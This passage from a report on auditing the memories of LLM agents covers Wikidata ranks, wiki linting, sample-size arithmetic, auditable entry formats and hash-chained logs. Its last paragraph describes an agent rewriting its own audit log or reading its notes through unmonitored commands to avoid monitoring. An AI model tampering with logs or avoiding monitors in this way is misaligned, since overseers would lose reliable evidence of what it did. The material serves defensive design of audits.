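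Showing the agents the date of the newest source record for every entry didn't clearly help. Three entries had newer records, and the dates didn't show which change affected the decision. Allowing four checks instead of two did help, and the agents then chose the prohibition in 89 percent of episodes. Nakayashiki wrote all the scenarios to include an outdated rule, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice.

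### Wikidata and wiki "lint"

Maintainers of large knowledge bases have established ways to keep them in order. On Wikidata, editors can attach references to a statement and give it one of three ranks. For a city's population, they might mark the latest count as preferred, leave older counts, with their dates, at normal, and mark a figure known to be wrong as deprecated. A deprecated statement stays visible, so another editor is less likely to add it again.

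Wikidata also has constraint checks, which flag likely mistakes such as a person with two dates of birth. They warn editors but generally don't prevent the edit, because some exceptions are correct. A single wrong date of birth would pass because it doesn't conflict with another value.

Agent-written wikis have a similar routine called linting, after the programs that scan code for likely mistakes. In *LLM Wiki*, Karpathy (2026) proposes that the agent periodically look for contradictions, claims that newer sources have replaced, pages with no incoming links, and gaps that a web search could fill. The agent also logs each pass. In Jones's version for conference planning, the instruction file has rules for retiring old trends and merging duplicate pages.

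Comparing every page with every other soon takes a lot of computation. One user who commented on Karpathy's proposal uses an ordinary program to find missing and unlinked pages, and a language model to look for contradictions only among recently changed pages and their neighbors. The user acknowledges that this method can miss a contradiction between two old pages, so it still needs an occasional check of all pages.

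The agent shouldn't necessarily fix every problem it finds on its own. *Absorbing Complexity* (2026), a design for financial agents, makes low-risk repairs automatically and queues high-impact changes for human review. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) keeps an "Error Book" with seven types of error. A program can detect broken links and badly formatted citations, but detecting unsupported facts and contradictions between pages requires a language model.

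References, ranks and constraint checks are established practice on Wikidata, while wiki linting is mostly a proposal with some users' reports. The Error Book comes with counts of the errors it detected, but these don't show whether removing the errors improved decisions. The controlled evidence comes from experiments such as Nakayashiki's and MemDoctor, which cover much smaller memories or shorter histories.

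### How large a sample?

An auditor can check a sample and estimate the error rate of the whole memory. Suppose a memory has 10,000 entries, and the auditor finds no errors in 300 chosen at random. If a share p of all entries were wrong, the chance of this result would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

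The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent, which still allows for almost 100 wrong entries. This bound holds only if the auditor recognizes every error in the sample. If the auditor notices only half of them, the bound doubles to about 2 percent.

The bound doesn't measure how much damage a wrong entry does. Suppose 4 percent of the agent's uses of memory involve one entry, the rate limit for API X. A random sample of 300 entries has only a 3 percent chance of including it. If the auditor instead draws 300 uses at random from a log, the chance of including it is 1 − 0.96³⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. Finding no errors would then mean that fewer than about 1 percent of uses involve a wrong entry. That share is usually more important than the share of entries that are wrong.

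| How the auditor samples | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Estimating the overall error rate | One wrong entry behind many decisions |
| By use | Finding errors that affect many decisions | A rarely used entry with serious consequences, such as an allergy |
| By age | Finding stale beliefs | A hasty conclusion from yesterday |
| By number of dependents | Finding errors that have spread to other entries | Entries whose links the agent never recorded |

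A sensible audit would combine these methods, checking some entries at random to estimate the error rate and using the remaining checks on entries that could do the most harm. It should also sample each subject separately, since NELL's overall accuracy did not show that its beliefs about card games had become worthless. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) divides its sample this way. Checking every claim in an encyclopedia written by a language model would cost too much, so its public audit covers 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects.

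### A minimal auditable entry

The format below combines the designs in this section with what the three audit questions require. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Entry 17 |
| Claim | Four requests to API X timed out within ten minutes |
| Status | Active. Cause unknown: outage, rate limit or expired key |
| Scope | Bulk imports on the basic plan |
| Source | Request log for 3 March, with a link to the four lines |
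| Rests on | No other entry |
| Writer and date | Coding agent, session 41, 3 March |
| Last check | None |
| Next check | Send one request after an hour |

*MemLineage* (2026) records several of these fields, including the writer, the time and the entries that a new entry is based on. It also stores a hash of the source, a short fingerprint calculated from the text, so an auditor can tell whether the source has changed. It doesn't record the last check or what would settle a doubt.

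The entry describes the present state, so a separate log has to preserve what happened to it:

| Date | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Write | The agent created entry 17 from the request log |
| 10 March | Use | The agent retrieved entry 17 and chose the backup service |
| 12 March | Check | One request to API X succeeded |
| 12 March | Change | The agent ruled out an expired key and marked "avoid API X", which rests on entry 17, for review |

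*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a more detailed log. Each record identifies the session, who acted, the inputs and outputs, and the results of any checks. It also contains a hash of the previous record, so if an old record is changed, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

### Cost, privacy and independence

Tracing one failure with MemTrace took GPT-5.4 between 0.3 and 1.9 million tokens, far too many to use on every answer. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, checks that needed no language model, such as comparing hashes, took microseconds. An auditor could run these checks on the whole memory and use a language model only on a sample. The system also needs storage for the original sessions, which it has to keep for as long as any entry depends on them.

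Those sessions may contain passwords, medical details or private messages. Shah and Kathrotia would reduce identifiers in the log to keyed hashes, which can't be reproduced without a secret key, and put the full text in a store with restricted access. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for its hosted agents, describes a way to erase the content of an old version while keeping the record of who changed it and when. An auditor can then no longer check a source that existed only in the erased text, so the agent should mark entries that relied on it as unverifiable.

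An auditor may also share the agent's mistakes. If every record gives the same wrong value, a check against memory will confirm it, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that finding such errors probably requires evidence from outside the memory. A different model won't solve this if it reads the same notes. *LLMPEDIA* searches for evidence using only the subject's name, so the article under review can't influence the search. An auditor of the coding agent could ask "What is the status of API X?" without mentioning the recorded failure, or send the API a request.

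Finally, an agent that can edit its own log can change the evidence, whether by mistake or on purpose. In Karpathy's wiki, the agent maintains the log as a text file, and only an instruction keeps it from rewriting old lines. Anthropic's service saves an unalterable version whenever a memory changes and records which session changed it, but it may delete older versions after 30 days, so an auditor who needs a longer history has to export them. A chain of hashes gives little protection if the agent can recalculate all of them, so Shah and Kathrotia put the log in a store that the agent can't modify. Even that log misses any use of an entry that the software doesn't monitor, such as when the agent reads a copy of its notes through an unmonitored command.
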